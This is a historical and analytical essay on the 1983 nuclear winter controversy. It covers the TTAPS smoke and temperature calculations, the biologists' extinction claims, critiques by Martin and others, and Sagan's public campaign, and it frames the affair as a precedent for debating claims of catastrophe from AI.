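# The nuclear winter controversy as a precedent for claims of extreme catastrophe

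## What was known about the effects of nuclear war before 1983

Nuclear winter is a severe, lasting cooling of the Earth's surface that smoke would cause if nuclear weapons set enough cities and forests on fire. In 1983 five American scientists, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS, from their initials), calculated that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union could cause one. Sagan, an astronomer and television celebrity, used the result to argue for very deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Later models produced milder cooling, critics accused the group of presenting politics as science, and historians still disagree about whether the affair influenced any government. Scientists rarely publish numerical estimates of an unprecedented global catastrophe and publicly tie them to a policy. This group did so early enough that their claims can be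 compared with four decades of later research, which makes the case a useful precedent for the present argument over whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

### The arms race in the early 1980s

Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, counted nearly 50,000 American and Soviet nuclear weapons, with a combined yield of about 15,000 megatons (one megaton, or Mt, is a million tons of TNT). About 18,000 of them were strategic weapons, meant to strike the other country's homeland. A typical strategic weapon had a yield of half a megaton, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

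Both governments justified these numbers by deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Their choice of targets matters for the climate because it determines what burns. Strategists distinguish counterforce attacks, on military forces, from countervalue attacks, on cities and industry. Sagan thought the distinction would mean little in practice. Many airfields, naval bases and command posts are in or near cities, and nuclear doctrine also called for attacks on "war-supporting" industry, which is almost always urban. The world had fewer than 2,500 cities of over 100,000 people, so the two arsenals held about twenty weapons for each. The target also determines the size of the weapon and the height at which it explodes. Destroying a missile silo takes a large weapon exploded at or near ground level, which throws dust high into the air. Attacking a city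 takes only a smaller weapon exploded overhead, which starts fires.

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and sped up the American build-up. His administration revived the B-1 bomber, pressed for the large MX missile and prepared to station new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. Opposition grew along with the build-up. The nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It drew an enormous crowd to Central Park in New York in June 1982, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. TTAPS did not announce their results until the end of October 1983, so it is hard to credit nuclear winter with the public's alarm.

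### Blast, fallout and ozone

Blast and heat were the obvious effects of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both bombs burst in the air, so the full danger of fallout became clear only with the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s, as Martin (1988) points out in *Nuclear winter*. Fallout is soil and other debris that a fireball sucks up and makes radioactive. In March 1954, the 15-megaton Bravo test at Bikini Atoll dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat some 90 miles downwind and on the people of Rongelap Atoll. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* puts the contaminated area at 7,000 square miles.

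In the same years, military strategists were debating whether to rely on blast or fire to destroy a target. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects* describes how they settled on blast, because every explosion was certain to produce it, and treated fire as secondary. This choice helps explain why the effects of smoke were neglected for so long. Research on nuclear fires focused on damage on the ground. A few writers mentioned smoke in the 1960s and 1970s, but nobody quantified its effect on sunlight.

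Dust got more attention. In an unpublicized 1956 study, the US Weather Bureau thought it conceivable that a war could raise enough dust to start a new ice age, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022). In 1975, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the dust from 10,000 Mt of large surface explosions would probably cool the Earth only slightly, no more than the 1883 eruption of Krakatau had, though the panel could not rule out something more dramatic.

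The panel worried more about ozone, a concern first raised about aircraft. Around 1970 scientists feared that supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The layer lies in the stratosphere, the air above the weather, where no rain washes anything out. Jet exhaust contains nitrogen oxides. Nuclear fireballs make them too, because nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide (NO) when air gets hot enough, and fireballs from weapons above about a megaton carry the gas into the stratosphere. There an NO molecule takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and becomes NO₂. When the NO₂ meets a free oxygen atom, the two react to form ordinary oxygen and NO, which can then destroy more ozone.

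The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had asked for the Academy's study in April 1974. The panel estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would destroy 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 percent over the Southern, and that the ozone would take years to recover.

This estimate soon stopped being a good description of a likely war. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress, gave two reasons in its 1979 report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Atmospheric chemists had revised their models, and serious ozone loss now seemed to require a thousand or more explosions of well over a megaton each, or explosions at very high altitude. The superpowers were also replacing their largest warheads with clusters of smaller ones on a single missile, and the fireballs from smaller warheads do not rise as high. OTA added that serious depletion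 remained possible and that the theory would probably change again.

### Schell's case for possible extinction

Three years later, ozone loss was central to the most widely read book on nuclear war of the period, Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which first ran as articles in the New Yorker. Schell, a journalist, called ozone loss the most important of the direct global effects. Fred Iklé, by then a senior official in Reagan's Defense Department, had earlier warned that severe ozone loss could "shatter the ecological structure" that keeps people alive. Schell wrote that if the loss reached the top of the Academy's range, people outdoors would suffer incapacitating sunburn within ten minutes and animals around the world might go blind.

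Schell wrote that nobody could say with confidence whether these effects would end the human species, but argued that even the risk of extinction differs in kind from every other risk and that people must weigh it accordingly. Schell also observed that fallout and ozone loss had both surprised experts, and saw no reason to think the surprises were over.

Schell did check the ozone figures with Michael McElroy, an atmospheric physicist at Harvard. McElroy replied that estimates of harm had fallen after 1975 and risen again since about 1977, and guessed that the Academy's numbers "would not be far off". His answer was fair on the chemistry but didn't address the warheads, which turned out to be the weak point.

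Brian Martin, an Australian mathematician active in the peace movement, wrote the sharpest early critique from Schell's own side. Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, accused Schell of repeatedly picking the worst interpretation of the evidence, then treating it as settled a few pages later. In present terms, the charge was that Schell had presented a worst-case estimate as the most likely result. For example, Schell described a 10,000 Mt attack on the United States alone, but Martin put the whole Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 Mt. Martin thought a major war might kill 500 million people directly and conceivably several hundred million more through hunger and economic collapse, leaving some four billion alive. Most of the reviews Martin had read, though, praised Schell's account of the effects and objected only to the politics.

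### Crutzen and Birks find the smoke

The calculation that weakened the ozone argument also led to the argument that replaced it. In 1981 the editor of Ambio, an environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, was planning a special issue on nuclear war and asked Paul Crutzen, who had done pioneering work on how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, to update the ozone predictions. Crutzen worked on the article with John Birks, a chemist from Colorado on a year's sabbatical at Crutzen's institute in Mainz. "The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon" (1982) is reprinted in Crutzen and Brauch (2016), *Paul J. Crutzen*.

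They ran two wars through their model. An old-style war of 10,000 Mt, fought with warheads of 1 and 10 Mt, removed about 65 percent of the ozone from the middle northern latitudes to the pole within 50 days, much as the Academy had said. Ambio's own scenario, 5,750 Mt mostly in warheads under a megaton, caused no significant loss. So the 1975 claim shrank mainly because the weapons had changed. As an account of what very large warheads would do, it stood up well. (Ozone loss has since returned to the list. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) expects it from nitrogen oxides and smoke together.)

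Crutzen had also spent several years measuring the gases that forest fires emit in Colorado and Brazil, and the two men began to consider what a war would burn. They assumed that it would set fire to a million square kilometers of forest, about the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden combined. They estimated that this would produce 200 to 400 million tons of smoke particles, based on the weight of wood on that land, the quarter of it that a wildfire usually consumes, and the smoke per ton burned. The fires would last about two months and each particle would stay up for five to ten days, so only a twelfth to a sixth of the total would be in the air at any one time. Spread over half the Northern Hemisphere, that smoke would still cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of 2 to 150.

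That range is wide because light falls exponentially with optical depth, a measure of how much light smoke blocks. Each added unit removes about 63 percent of the light that would otherwise pass straight through. Light is reduced by a factor of 2 at an optical depth of about 0.7 and by a factor of 150 at about 5, so a sevenfold difference in optical depth produces a 75-fold difference in light.

In their paper, Crutzen and Birks named burning cities and industrial centers as a possibly enormous source of smoke, but left them out of their calculations for lack of data. They also calculated no temperatures, writing only that land temperatures and winds would probably change in important ways. They predicted that many survivors would starve because of darkness and polluted air. Crutzen later remembered the paper as having concluded that the continents would cool strongly, but it did not say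 this. As Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) note in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, the paper did not address temperature reduction. TTAPS calculated that reduction in 1983.

### From a war to a harvest

Sunlight normally passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Black smoke absorbs sunlight but lets much of the infrared escape, so the air around the smoke warms while the ground below loses heat that the sun no longer replaces. How long this lasts depends largely on the height of the smoke. Rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years.

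The superpowers had already exploded hundreds of megatons in atmospheric tests without any visible cooling, which is an obvious objection to the nuclear winter theory. Sagan answered that the tests were spread over many years, took place on deserts, tundra and coral atolls, and set nothing on fire.

Putting a number on the cooling is much harder, because a forecaster has to get a whole chain of things right. Scouras and colleagues set out the physical links, and the effect on food comes after them:

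1. War scenario: how many weapons explode, how large they are, where and at what height.
2. Fuel: how much wood, oil and other flammable material lies within reach of each explosion.
3. Fire: how far the flames spread, whether rubble smothers them, and whether they merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with winds rushing inward from all sides.
4. Smoke: how much of it the fuel gives off, and how black it is.
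5. Lofting: how high the fire's own heat drives the smoke, how much rain removes on the way, and whether sunlight then warms the dark cloud and lifts it further.
6. Spread: how far winds carry the smoke, and how fast its particles clump together and fall.
7. Cooling: how much light the remaining smoke blocks, and how far heat stored in the oceans softens the result.
8. Harvests: which crops fail, and whether people can get by on stored food or by eating grain that would have gone to livestock.

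Nobody can test the whole chain, and the National Academies stress that uncertainty accumulates along it. The amount of smoke in the stratosphere is roughly the burned area multiplied by the fuel per unit area, the share of fuel that burns, the smoke produced per ton burned, and the share of smoke that rises high enough. Overestimating each of these five factors twofold makes the smoke estimate 32 times too high. The effect levels off, however, because more smoke changes little once the ground is nearly dark. Errors therefore matter most in the middle of the range of smoke amounts.

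### Two hypotheses about dire forecasts

Sociologists who study protest movements use the term "radical flank effect" for the way an extreme position helps or harms moderate proposals for the same cause. It can make those proposals look reasonable, or it can discredit everyone who seems close to it. In 1983 the moderate proposals were a freeze and negotiated reductions. The extreme positions came from Schell, who wanted to rearrange world politics, and soon from Sagan, who wanted arsenals cut to a small percentage of their size. The concept fits imperfectly, because a forecast of climate catastrophe is a factual claim and can be correct however radical it sounds.

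The direst projections of nuclear winter may have strengthened the case for arms reduction, or they may have damaged the credibility of the scientists who made them. Both could be true, for different audiences or in different years. The reception of Schell's book already gives some support to both possibilities. Reviewers admired its account of the effects, while Sagan complained that some policymakers dismissed such warnings as alarmist.

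Martin suspected that neither audience would do much, arguing that fear tends to paralyze people and that governments follow their political and economic interests whatever the forecast. In the same essay, written in March 1983, Martin said that no one had shown how a nuclear war could kill more than a tiny fraction of the people living far from the explosions. In late April, about a hundred scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to review the TTAPS results.

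## The 1983 calculation of a nuclear winter

TTAPS published their calculation in the journal Science on December 23, 1983, nearly two months after announcing the results to the press. *Nuclear Winter* (1983) gave figures for the smoke from burning cities and the change in temperature, both of which Crutzen and Birks had raised without calculating. Physics Today reported in 1985 that the five men had backgrounds in asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms. All three fill an atmosphere with particles that block the sun, and the group reused models from volcano research for the war study.

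### From warheads to smoke

TTAPS considered several dozen possible wars. Their baseline was an exchange of 5,000 Mt, in 10,400 explosions of 0.1 to 10 Mt each. In the table in Sagan's Foreign Affairs article, 57 percent of this yield goes off at the surface and 20 percent hits urban or industrial areas. In *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, a 1988 review of the research for the US Air Force, Muench, Banta and colleagues equated the baseline with about 40 percent of the strategic weapons of the time, and noted that later expert committees chose much the same kind of war. They thought that people probably disagreed more about how a nuclear war would be fought than about anything else in the calculation.

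TTAPS next estimated the area that burns by assuming that everything flammable catches fire wherever the flash delivers at least 20 calories of heat per square centimeter, and that nothing burns outside that area. Muench and colleagues compared this dose to 20 minutes of midday sunshine delivered in one second. The estimate could be too low, because fires can spread beyond the area, or too high, because collapsed buildings can smother fires within it.

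Sagan gave the remaining inputs for cities in the table's notes, so anyone can redo the multiplication. The unit is the teragram (Tg), a million metric tons.

- Inner cities: 12,000 square kilometers burn. Each square centimeter loses 10 grams of fuel, and 1.1 percent of the burned fuel rises as smoke. That makes about 13 Tg.
- Suburbs: 230,000 square kilometers burn, with 1.5 grams of fuel lost per square centimeter and 3.6 percent rising as smoke. That makes about 124 Tg.

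About nine-tenths of the city smoke came from suburbs, where a thin layer of fuel covered an area nearly as large as the United Kingdom. Forest and grass fires brought the baseline total to about 225 Tg. Muench and colleagues gave averages for the urban inputs instead (1.9 grams burned per square centimeter, with 2.7 percent of it becoming smoke), and their figures produce a city total within about 10 percent of the same value. Only a fifth of this smoke was black carbon soot.

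Surface explosions add dust. For an attack of 3,000 Mt on military targets alone, TTAPS assumed that nothing burned, "not a blade of grass" in Sagan's words, and that each megaton lifted 25,000 tons of fine dust into the upper atmosphere. Sagan reported that even the mildest of the five wars in the table would temporarily cool the land by roughly the 10°C of an ice age. Muench and colleagues compared the amount of dust with that from the largest volcanic eruptions of the past 200 years, which seem to have cooled the surface by 1 or 2°C, and concluded that the effect would be noticeable but not disastrous. Part of the disagreement may arise because the usual figure for volcanic cooling is an average over land and sea, while TTAPS reported temperatures for land.

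### From smoke to darkness

Two short formulas connect the mass of smoke to the loss of light:

τ = kM/A

share of light that passes straight through = e^(−τ)

Here τ (tau) is the optical depth, M is the mass of smoke, A is the area it covers, and k is the area of sunlight each gram can block. The formulas treat the smoke as an even layer with the sun directly overhead.

Suppose that 150 Tg (1.5 × 10¹⁴ grams) of smoke spreads over the belt between 30 and 70 degrees north, where most of the fighting would take place. The belt has an area of about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters. If k is 2 square meters per gram, the optical depth is 2 × 1.5/1.1, or about 2.7, and about 7 percent of the sunlight gets through. Half as much smoke gives an optical depth of 1.4 and lets 26 percent through, and a quarter as much gives 0.7 and lets 51 percent through.

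The value of k is realistic for this purpose. According to Muench and colleagues, TTAPS used 2.0 square meters per gram for absorption by smoke. The figure for very pure soot is about 10, but smoke from a burning city also contains oils and other products that are less black. (Smoke also scatters light, so less than 7 percent would arrive in a straight line, though much of the scattered light would still reach the ground.) The blackness of the smoke matters as much as its mass. If the smoke were as black as pure soot, even a quarter of the original 150 Tg would let only about 3 percent of the light through.

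In 1983 nobody knew any of these inputs even to within a factor of two. In Sagan's own table, 1.1 percent of the fuel in inner cities turns into smoke in the baseline war and 3.3 percent in another case. Many cities burned in the Second World War, but *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust* (Pittock, Ackerman, Crutzen and colleagues, 1986) reported hardly any quantitative information about mass fires, even from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. (Ackerman and Turco, who co-wrote it, were also members of TTAPS.) If the estimates of fuel and of smoke per ton of fuel are both double the true values, the true amount of smoke is a quarter of the calculated amount. In the example, that reduction would change deep gloom to half of normal sunlight.

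The early studies, though, already had so much smoke that adding more would change little. Muench and colleagues noted that they all had large areas with an optical depth of 4 or more, which lets through at most 2 percent of the light. Richard Lindzen, a Harvard meteorologist, said at a seminar that it made no difference whether the true figure was 3 or 30, because the ground would get practically no sun either way. Starting from 4, doubling the smoke blocks the last 2 percent, while halving it lets in 14 percent. A severalfold underestimate of the smoke would therefore have changed the TTAPS result little, but a large overestimate would have changed it a great deal.

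### From darkness to cold

TTAPS used a one-dimensional model to calculate how the loss of light would affect temperature. Such a model calculates the climate for a single column of air, in which light, heat and particles move up and down but no wind carries them sideways.

No climate model of the time could represent the thousands of separate smoke plumes that would rise in the first days after a war. According to Muench and colleagues, the early investigators therefore skipped perhaps the first one to four days and began with an even cloud of smoke, 500 to 1,000 kilometers across and reaching from the ground to a height of about 10 kilometers. Large fires create their own rain clouds, so this left open how much smoke rain would already have removed. Muench and colleagues tested this with five simulations of a burning city. In most of them rain removed less than 5 percent of the smoke, so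 if the simulations are right, skipping those days had little effect on the result.

After that, how long the cold lasts depends on how quickly rain clears the air. In the normal atmosphere, about 60 percent of the soot in the lowest kilometer disappears every day, but only about 8 percent near a height of 10 kilometers, where half the smoke is still there after eight days. TTAPS assumed that rain washed particles out of the whole lower atmosphere. Sagan pointed out that this could make the calculated winter too short, because the upper part of that layer may be very dry and warm smoke above cold ground would keep the air from mixing. Michael MacCracken of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a similar calculation with slower removal. Temperatures fell slightly further, and the cold took twice as long both to reach its worst point and to ease.

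The three cases that mattered most in the later argument were these:

| Case | Explosions | Yield on cities | Smoke | Lowest average land temperature | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 Mt baseline | 10,400 | 1,000 Mt | About 225 Tg | About −23°C | Below freezing for several months |
| 10,000 Mt severe | 16,160 | 1,500 Mt | More than the baseline | Lower than the baseline | Below freezing for many months; a year or more until daylight is normal |
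| 100 Mt city attack | 1,000 | 100 Mt | More than 100 Tg | About −23°C | Below freezing for about two months |

In the cases they called nominal, TTAPS gave each uncertain input its most probable value. In the severe cases, they used more adverse values that they still considered plausible, including six times as much fine dust per megaton. Average daylight over the Northern Hemisphere falls to about 0.1 percent of normal in the 10,000 Mt severe case. In the baseline and the city attack, it falls to a few percent, about what reaches the ground under a dense overcast.

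Sagan told readers of Foreign Affairs that other groups had already made half a dozen confirmatory calculations. They had, and the results were close. MacCracken got a drop of 30 to 60°C in the middle of continents, the Soviet modeler Vladimir Aleksandrov 20 to 40°C, and TTAPS 30 to 40°C. Muench and colleagues were not very impressed by the agreement, because the groups had used identical or similar estimates of soot production, particle size and light absorption, and all had skipped the early stage of the fires. With so little light left in every version, similar cooling was almost inevitable. The agreement was good evidence that TTAPS had made no gross mistake in computing temperatures, but it did little to show that there would be that much smoke.

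### Choices that favored a severe result

When Muench and colleagues visited four research centers in March 1984, the scientists there were unanimous that the early researchers had calculated responsibly. Where data were missing, the researchers had chosen middle values, though one could argue for higher or lower ones. Martin agreed in 1988 that some of the scenarios looked reasonable in general terms, but he argued that TTAPS and the biologists who worked with them had made a series of other assumptions that brought out the worst case. Some of these concerned the structure of the model, and others concerned which results to present most prominently.

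The most important omission is the ocean. Water stores a great deal of heat, and in a real war winds would carry some of it over the land. TTAPS calculated dramatic cooling for land and very little for the sea, but included no transfer of heat between them. The text of the paper discusses the moderating effect of the oceans, but the abstract gives only the land temperatures, −15 to −25°C for many wars of several thousand megatons, and doesn't mention oceans. As Martin observed, most readers and commentators concentrated on the abstract and the tables.

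Sagan was more open about this in Foreign Affairs. He explained that the model was one-dimensional, that coasts would be less cold than the interior, and that, by preliminary estimates, winds might reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety", so the temperatures he reported included that margin. He also left out the two effects that could have made the smoke last longer, so his omissions did not all point the same way. But 30 percent was a large correction to omit, and the three-dimensional models that soon followed made it larger.

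The treatment of sunlight is less clearly biased. TTAPS used an annual average, although the effect of a war depends heavily on its date. MacCracken expected a summer war to bring dark, nearly winter-like conditions to the middle latitudes, and a winter war to make the winter somewhat more severe. An average therefore understates some effects of a July war and greatly overstates those of a January war. Sagan stated in the note under his temperature graph that the starting point was an average over all latitudes and seasons. The abstract doesn't mention seasons, and someone who read only "subfreezing land temperatures for months" would have had no reason to think the month of the war mattered.

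TTAPS drew their most surprising claim from the 100 Mt case. They wrote in the abstract that the threshold for major climatic effects might be very low, since only about 100 Mt exploded over large cities could bring months of frost. The case involves 1,000 warheads of 0.1 Mt each, all exploding over the centers of 100 cities. People often misread it as a hundred bombs on a hundred cities, or as any war of 100 Mt. The number of explosions appears in the table of scenarios but not in the abstract.

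With Sagan's inputs of 10 grams of fuel per square centimeter and 3.3 percent of it turning to smoke, producing 100 Tg of smoke requires burning about 30,000 square kilometers of inner city. That is two and a half times the inner-city area burned in the baseline war, which has fifty times the yield. Each warhead would have to burn about 30 square kilometers of dense city without overlapping its neighbors. Martin thought that any militarily realistic use of 100 Mt would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

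He also complained more generally that the scenarios cover a huge range of megatonnage but a narrow range of soot, so nuclear winter seems to follow almost regardless of how the war is fought. If TTAPS had chosen wars that produced a wide range of soot, the result would have looked much more sensitive to targeting. This seems right, but TTAPS needn't have acted in bad faith, because a modeler who wants to know whether a small war could cause a disaster will naturally look for a small war that does.

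The threshold was also vaguer than it sounded. In Foreign Affairs, Sagan called it "very rough" and put it at around a few hundred explosions over cities, or about 100 Tg of smoke released more or less at once. Under the formula for optical depth, light declines gradually as smoke increases, with no sudden drop at 100 Tg. In the belt used in the example above, 80 Tg of smoke lets through 23 percent of the light, 100 Tg 16 percent, and 120 Tg 11 percent. The lack of a sharp threshold became important when Sagan proposed to cut arsenals to below it.

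### The biologists and extinction

The same issue of Science carried a companion paper, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich, Harte, Harwell and colleagues, 1983), on how the cold and dark would affect living things. Its lead author was the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, known for *The Population Bomb*, and Sagan was one of the other 19. The paper concluded that a large war could destroy the biological support systems of civilization, at least in the Northern Hemisphere. A large fraction of the Earth's animals, plants and microorganisms might die out. The human population might conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or lower, and "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded". Ehrlich and colleagues presented these conclusions as the consensus of a scientific meeting.

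In his summary for Foreign Affairs, Sagan wrote that a drop of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and corn production in the United States, even if every farm and railway still worked. Cities hold about a week's food. Stored grain might feed the survivors for more than a year, but without transport or public order they could not reach most of it. The ground would freeze to a depth of about a meter, and fresh water would turn to ice. In the dark sea, the microscopic plants at the bottom of the food chain would die, then the animals that eat them, and finally the fish. Tropical species would be especially vulnerable because they have never had to survive a winter, and two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator.

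The severity of these effects depends on the war assumed, and the biologists used the 10,000 Mt severe case rather than the TTAPS baseline. Many plants can just about produce as much energy as they use at the few percent of normal light that remains in the baseline, but photosynthesis stops at the 0.1 percent that remains in the severe case.

According to MacCracken, whom Martin cites, the TTAPS draft had a baseline of 10,000 Mt and a mistake that made the smoke density wrong by a factor of two. When TTAPS corrected the mistake, they also changed the baseline to 5,000 Mt, and the two changes canceled out, so the baseline climate stayed the same. The biologists had been working with a maximum case they considered plausible, which matched the 10,000 Mt severe case after the correction. So they may not have picked the severe case for being the worst of the finished results. They still kept it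 as their reference case, citing its importance for policy.

The biologists also applied the land temperatures to the whole globe, according to Martin. This is hard to defend, because the TTAPS figures were for the interiors of northern continents, and Sagan himself wrote in Foreign Affairs that the oceans, which cover about 70 percent of the Earth, would cool by a few degrees at most. Islands and coasts, where a good part of humanity lives, and most of the Southern Hemisphere would have had much milder weather than the biologists assumed.

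The claim about human extinction has even less support. Martin pointed out that Ehrlich and colleagues raised it only in their paper's summary and conclusion. They listed hazards without explaining precisely how everyone could die. They also left out what would help people survive. Rich countries could stretch their food a long way by eating grain instead of feeding it to animals, and by eating less. Poor countries depend on imported food, but they also export food and grow cash crops on land that could feed their own people.

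Martin's example was Tasmania, the island south of Australia, in the hemisphere that would suffer least. It has plenty of hydroelectric power for heat and light, a modest population, and many sheep, which could feed people through a failed harvest. Anyone arguing that extinction is plausible would have to explain how all the people there would die.

Sagan's best answer was that nobody understood how the hazards would interact. Cold, darkness, toxic smoke, radioactivity and ultraviolet light might together do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and no one had tested the combination, even in an aquarium. That is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of survival, but it doesn't explain how everyone would die, and it applies much less to Tasmania than to Ohio. The paper claimed only that extinction could not be excluded. That is a very weak claim, which was probably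 true and which the example of Tasmania doesn't refute. But it fits a chance of one in three as well as a chance of one in a million, and the abstract doesn't indicate which is closer.

The wording is also less careful in the abstract than in the conclusion. *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter*, an appeal to conservationists, quotes the conclusion that human extinction could not be excluded if darkness and cold enveloped the entire planet. The abstract omits that condition. In it, Ehrlich and colleagues first consider whether the Southern Hemisphere would be affected, then write that many species could disappear "in either case", and go straight on to human extinction.

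### The case for reporting the worst

Ehrlich and colleagues were open about concentrating on a bad case. They wrote that decision-makers "should be fully apprised" of what could follow from the scenarios most likely to have long-term effects. This is a serious argument, because a government that plans only for the most likely outcome of a nuclear war may overlook the one that would matter most, and nobody could correct the estimate afterwards.

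Sagan (1983), writing in the Sunday supplement Parade, also argued that scientists' conservatism had led to a dangerous tendency to underestimate the effects of nuclear weapons. He thought this conservatism usually served scientists well, but doubted that it was a good habit when billions of lives were at stake. His example was the Bravo test, whose fallout reached Rongelap because the bomb had about twice the expected yield and the wind shifted at the last minute. Nearly all the children there later developed lumps in their thyroid glands.

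Bravo is one case of experts underestimating a danger, which doesn't show that they usually do. Fears of massive ozone loss, by contrast, had just shrunk once researchers took account of smaller warheads. Sagan also set himself a stricter rule in the first sentence of his Foreign Affairs article, where he wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims to be taken seriously. One can hold both views, since it may take strong evidence to show that a catastrophe is likely and much weaker evidence to show that it deserves attention. But a writer who does so has to tell the reader each time whether the question is how likely the catastrophe is or whether it deserves attention.

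Martin thought that much of the quarrel over the nuclear winter theory arose because its supporters were trying to show that the worst might happen, while its critics wanted to know what was most likely. The critics demanded that the supporters prove a nuclear winter with a high degree of certainty. Each side could therefore find the other unreasonable even if neither had made a mistake in physics. The critics' demand was too strong, since a 10 percent chance of global famine would be an excellent reason to change nuclear policy. But the supporters still needed some way to tell a 10 percent chance from a negligible one, which they couldn't do just by showing that a disaster was possible.

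Dam builders face the same problem, and they handle it by asking about the worst flood in a hundred years, or in ten thousand, so that the size of the flood always comes with a frequency. Nuclear war has no such record, and any probability in 1983 would have been largely a guess. Even so, the biologists could have set out the consequences of the baseline and severe cases side by side and labeled each, as TTAPS had already done for temperature. Ehrlich and colleagues instead described the severe case in their abstract as what could follow "a large-scale nuclear war", and a member of Congress who read only the abstract would not have known that a milder estimate existed.

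## The public launch and Sagan's case for deep arms cuts

Most people who heard of nuclear winter in 1983 did so before Science published the papers. Sagan had already described the results in a Sunday newspaper supplement and at a televised conference. He had also written an article for Foreign Affairs, a journal read by diplomats and strategists, arguing that the nuclear powers should cut their arsenals by more than 90 percent.

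### From closed review to publication

The closed review of the TTAPS results took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from April 22 to 26. About 40 biologists also met that month to work out how the cold and dark would affect living things.

The publicity began in April too. The organizers of a conference planned for the autumn hired Porter & Novelli, a public relations agency, and its chairman later said the campaign had cost $100,000. The figure comes from *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (1985), a hostile article in Reason magazine. But Martin, who was more sympathetic, also thought the promoters had spent at least "many tens of thousands of dollars".

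Three of the five TTAPS scientists worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonizing the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded the director to drop his objections. The article cites David Grinspoon, a planetary scientist who knew all five, as saying that Sagan contributed little of the science but that the group needed his fame to get through the coming controversy. Sagan told the planners of the Galileo space probe not to expect much from him for a year or so because he was busy "saving the world from nuclear holocaust".

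Sagan's article in Parade appeared on Sunday, October 30. Estimates of the magazine's reach range from more than 10 million (Smithsonian magazine) to 30 million (Martin's paper). The cover carried a picture of a half-darkened globe dotted with snow and the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. Sagan wrote that land temperatures would stay below freezing for months "even for a summer war" and that the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low". He said that more than 100 scientists had scrutinized the results and that only "points of detail" were still in dispute. He admitted that the group might have overlooked something that would make the effects milder, but thought it more likely that they had overlooked further harm.

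The biologists wrote in Science that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan used stronger wording, writing in Parade that there seemed to be "a real possibility" of it and in Foreign Affairs of "a real danger". Nobody had produced new evidence about extinction to justify the change.

The conference opened the next day at the Sheraton Washington Hotel and ran until November 1. The All Our Yesterdays blog post *October 30, 1983* (2023) reports that the organizers started it on Halloween and wanted as much public and political attention as possible. About 600 scientists and environmentalists came, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. Four Soviet scientists, including Evgeni Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, joined by satellite from Moscow and said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. The agency's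 chairman also thought the campaign had been lucky with the news. American troops had just invaded Grenada, and the military restricted what reporters there could cover, so they soon ran out of material and came home needing another story.

Some scientists at the time disputed more than the details. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, told Time that the projections were "premature". His colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory thought they might be two or three times too severe.

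Sagan's Foreign Affairs article came out in the journal's winter issue and listed both Science papers as "in press". Science published them on December 23, almost eight weeks after Parade. In the meantime, millions of people had heard the conclusions, while most scientists had no published paper to check them against. Critics later cited this order as evidence of bias. Sagan went to the public first because officials in Washington believed a nuclear war could be won, or at least survived, and he doubted that a scientific paper alone would change their minds. But the delay made omissions in the Parade article harder to catch. In it he described the smallest war as "a mere 100 megatons" exploded over cities and did not mention that it took 1,000 warheads.

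### Ralph Nader's question

The conference organizers wanted to leave policy out. Their steering committee thought that nuclear strategy and political implications "would detract from the central scientific message". Martin reprints an exchange that shows how hard the rule was to keep. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, asked Sagan whether a successful first strike would be suicide for the country that launched it. Sagan replied that this was "a policy area" which he didn't want to discuss at length, but added that destroying all the enemy's major fixed targets would exceed the threshold. Nader told him he was drawing too fine a line. Sagan then said that if Nation A made an effective strike on Nation B's forces alone, there was an excellent chance that A had "thereby committed suicide", even if B did nothing in return.

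Martin wondered whether calling the countries A and B stopped this from being policy. He compared the scientists to guides who lead people a long way down one of several possible roads, then refuse to go further because that would be policy.

This is a little unfair to Sagan, because Nader asked him a factual question, which he could answer without recommending anything. The weakness of his answer was its assumptions about how many warheads a first strike needs and what would burn around the targets. Atmospheric scientists had no special knowledge of the first and little data on the second.

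The rule was still useful to the campaign. Randall Kehler, who coordinated the nuclear freeze movement, told Time that nobody could dismiss the study as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists". According to the same report, Sagan's main political lesson was that warheads should be cut from 17,000 to fewer than 1,000.

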